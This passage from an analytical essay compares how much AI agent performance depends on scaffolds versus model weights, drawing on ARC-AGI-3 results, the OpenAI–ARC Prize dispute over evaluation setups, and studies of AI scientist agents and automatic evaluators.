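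None of the scaffolds that stored skills did measurably better on the new puzzles. In one version, a stronger model, GLM, played through the whole series with expert guidance, solved 98% of the puzzles and wrote every stored program and note. A Qwen model then had access to all this material but could not apply it to the new puzzles.

Training the weights worked much better. Out of 100 new puzzles, the untrained Qwen solved 31 in a simple loop with no memory and 18 in the full scaffold. With expert guidance in the scaffold, it solved between 22 and 33. After training on an expert's guidance, it solved between 47 and 52. It had partly learned how to operate the scaffold, but it also beat the 31 it had solved in the simple loop before training, so it had learned something about the puzzles themselves. This model carried what it learned to new problems through its weights, though a stronger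 one might have made better use of the notes.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of turn-based games with no instructions. The agent sees a 64×64 grid of colored squares and a list of legal actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it uses on each level compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

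ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward visible notes but loses its private reasoning between actions. The adapted setup uses the memory features that the model's developer provides. For OpenAI's models, it preserves private reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

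*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest results in both setups. ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but not the setup used.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (setup not named) |

The 70.3% figure is the better evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra generalizes with almost no help. Nothing in the standard setup explains the games, searches for moves or checks a plan, so the model must have worked out most of the rules itself. The figure is probably too low as a measure of its ability, though, because the model has to reconstruct its thinking from notes before every action. The human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember their thinking from a moment earlier.

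The 100% score supports the claim that the system generalizes without redesign, because the adapted setup uses the same general memory features in every game and contains no game-specific knowledge. The score does not show that the model could do as well without those features. But it would also be wrong to credit the scaffold with solving the remaining 30%, since the scaffold preserves the model's own work. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes roughly this mistake in its title, although the article is right to warn against comparing scores from different setups.

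Extra computing does not explain the difference either. On the games that GPT-6 Astra solved in both setups, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one. Its best adapted run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best standard run. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in the adapted setup, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard one. If the "none" setting turns off private reasoning, much of the gain must come from keeping a better record of the game.

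The skeptical argument about selection is weak here. At maximum effort in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. A system that tried thousands of moves in the game and kept the best ones could not have used so few actions. The model may have tried out moves in its reasoning, but only after learning enough about the game to predict their effects.

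There is more doubt about how unfamiliar the games were. In the standard setup, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. ARC Prize had released 25 public games by then, and developers could have trained their models on those or on similar games they made themselves. If they did, the scores would show generalization to new games of a known kind, which is more than memorization but less than success on an unfamiliar kind of task.

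#### Fair comparisons and normal use

The two setups came out of a dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) said in July that the official test discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI argued that tests should use the same settings as its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

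OpenAI has the better argument about generalization, because a model that fails when the software deletes its reasoning may still be able to handle unfamiliar games. A common interface is useful for comparing companies, but it is not neutral if some models depend on retained reasoning more than others. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard setup but scores slightly lower in ARC Prize's overall list.

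#### Work that moved from the scaffold to the model

People can also build a strategy into a scaffold. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a scaffold called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It makes the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. The same weights scored 13.3% with the official interface and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings.

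Schema's figure is somewhat inflated because the system used more reasoning effort to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, and its designers could study the public games beforehand. Even so, an increase of this size means that GPT-5.6 Sol could already write and revise models of unfamiliar games, though it didn't do so effectively with the simpler interfaces. People decided that it should work that way, so they deserve much of the credit for the 95%.

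Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did something similar without Schema. In its notes, it developed a shorthand for the objects, rules and plans in each game. In another setup, PRO-LONG, it could also run code. When it played a maze game with guards there, it wrote a program to find routes, then separate programs for combat, for moving patrols and for checking its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize sensibly treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, but the model had written the tools. A scaffold's contribution to one model can evidently become part of the next model's own ability.

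Weaker models still need a scaffold. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) reports a score of 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard with an open Qwen model on a single graphics card. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and were not trained on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive alone. This is good evidence that a fixed system can handle new games, but much weaker evidence of what the Qwen model could do with a bare interface.

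Some studies go further and change only the game. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), for instance, kept the initial prompt, tools, model and reasoning setting of each of its two agents the same across all 25 public games. This prevents anyone from adjusting the prompt for a difficult game, but people who know the public games may still design the prompt with those games in mind.

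Models are less reliable when they have to redesign the scaffold themselves. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build a complete scaffold, play five games with it and then revise all its code twice. Across 27 such sequences, scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Even when a scaffold did well, the next revision did not always help in other games and sometimes damaged abilities the system already had. The best systems steered by people still did better.

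### Eight sciences and two thin scaffolds

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a study from April 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion about scaffolds. It tested three models in two scaffolds on simulated research tasks from eight domains, in more than 25,000 runs. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, had a known procedure. Others, such as identifying the ions in a chemical sample or working out how a hidden circuit is wired, required the agent to form and test hypotheses.

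The researchers also gave each model separate questions from each domain. They used item response theory, which accounts for differences in question difficulty, to estimate the model's knowledge and reasoning ability in that domain. They then built a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

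The abstract attributes the 41.4% to the base model. This is a little loose, because the researchers measured reasoning ability separately in each domain, so the figure also reflects how well a model suited the subject. A larger problem is that the models differed much more than the two scaffolds did. One model was a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out more than a year later. Both scaffolds were simple loops that let the model call tools and showed it the results, and neither had an archive of earlier attempts or a search procedure.

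The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the scaffold's share of the variation depends on which models are compared. In a standard analysis of variance on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each tested in both setups, the setup accounts for 91% of the variation among the six scores, the model for 6%, and their interaction for the rest. Adding one older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% and 38.3%, reverses the result, with the model accounting for 64% and the setup for 34%. This second comparison is rough because Sol's scores come from the public games. So a scaffold share of 1.5% means that the two scaffolds tested made little difference to the three models tested, and it is very weak evidence about AlphaEvolve's scaffold.

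The study also examined how the agents reasoned. Another model labeled each step in the records as a hypothesis, a piece of evidence, a test and so on:

- In 68% of the records, the agent gathered some evidence and then ignored it.
- In 53%, it stated a hypothesis without testing it.
- In 26%, it changed its mind because evidence had contradicted it.

The pattern was much the same whether the task required following a procedure or testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, assigned the labels, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

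In another experiment, the researchers put part of an earlier successful run into the agent's context. One or two successful steps were enough to improve the results on tasks such as predicting properties with machine learning, but on tasks that required hypotheses, the agent improved only when it received nearly the whole solution. This is evidence against generalization in these models, since a good start didn't help them finish the reasoning themselves.

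Success was also unreliable. On two of the hardest domains, the chance that all four to six attempts would succeed fell below 5%. This is a much stricter standard than pass@*k*, which requires only one success. If each attempt at a task has a 55% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 98%, while the chance that all five succeed is 5%. One success is enough for a discovery system with a verifier, but a scientist who can't check the answer needs reliability.

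The paper concludes that better scaffolds alone cannot repair these failures. Its experiments don't establish this, because neither scaffold required the agent to test anything. Schema does require testing. It compares the agent's rules with the full record of the game, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better with it than without it. However, Schema depends on a game that gives an exact answer after every move, and most scientific evidence is less definite.

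### Tasks with no automatic check

AlphaEvolve cannot run without an evaluator, so the third claim is true of it by design. It is less clear whether the claim holds for AI systems in general. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called that model impressive but predicted that it would do best where answers can be verified and would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

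If there is such a gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks, one possible cause is that systems need an evaluator while they work. The strongest models no longer seem to need one. Claude Opus 5 wrote its olympiad proofs without any outside verifier, and people checked them afterwards. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent can see which level it has reached but never its score.

Training is a more likely cause of the gap. Developers use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and it is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good research question or writing a clear explanation. If training is the cause, removing the evaluator from a scaffold is a poor test of the gap, because the model has already learned from other evaluators. The gap would then be a limit on the model's own generalization, since skill at checkable tasks would carry over only partly to open-ended ones.

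Agents can now build some of the evaluators. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe a system that uses the same software for research in several areas of computing. Each task still needs a program to score candidates, but agents can draft it from a person's written brief. Other agents review the design, and the system checks that the final evaluation is independent of the one used during the search. The system produced an optimization method that matched or beat a standard one on five of seven unseen simulated control tasks. This shows that the method generalizes to new control tasks, but it doesn't show that the system can take on new kinds of research.

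Automatic drafting of evaluators weakens the claim that people have to build them, but the task must still have a result that a program can score. For many open-ended tasks, nobody can write down in advance what a good answer is. Researchers could test systems on such tasks by having experts compare human and AI work without knowing which is which. They would need many judges, since experts often disagree about whether a research question is interesting. They would also have to include the attempts that the developers would rather leave out.

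ARC Prize accepts that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. It is developing ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones, and hopes to launch it in early 2027. If a program also grades that test, the test will measure invention only where success is easy to recognize.
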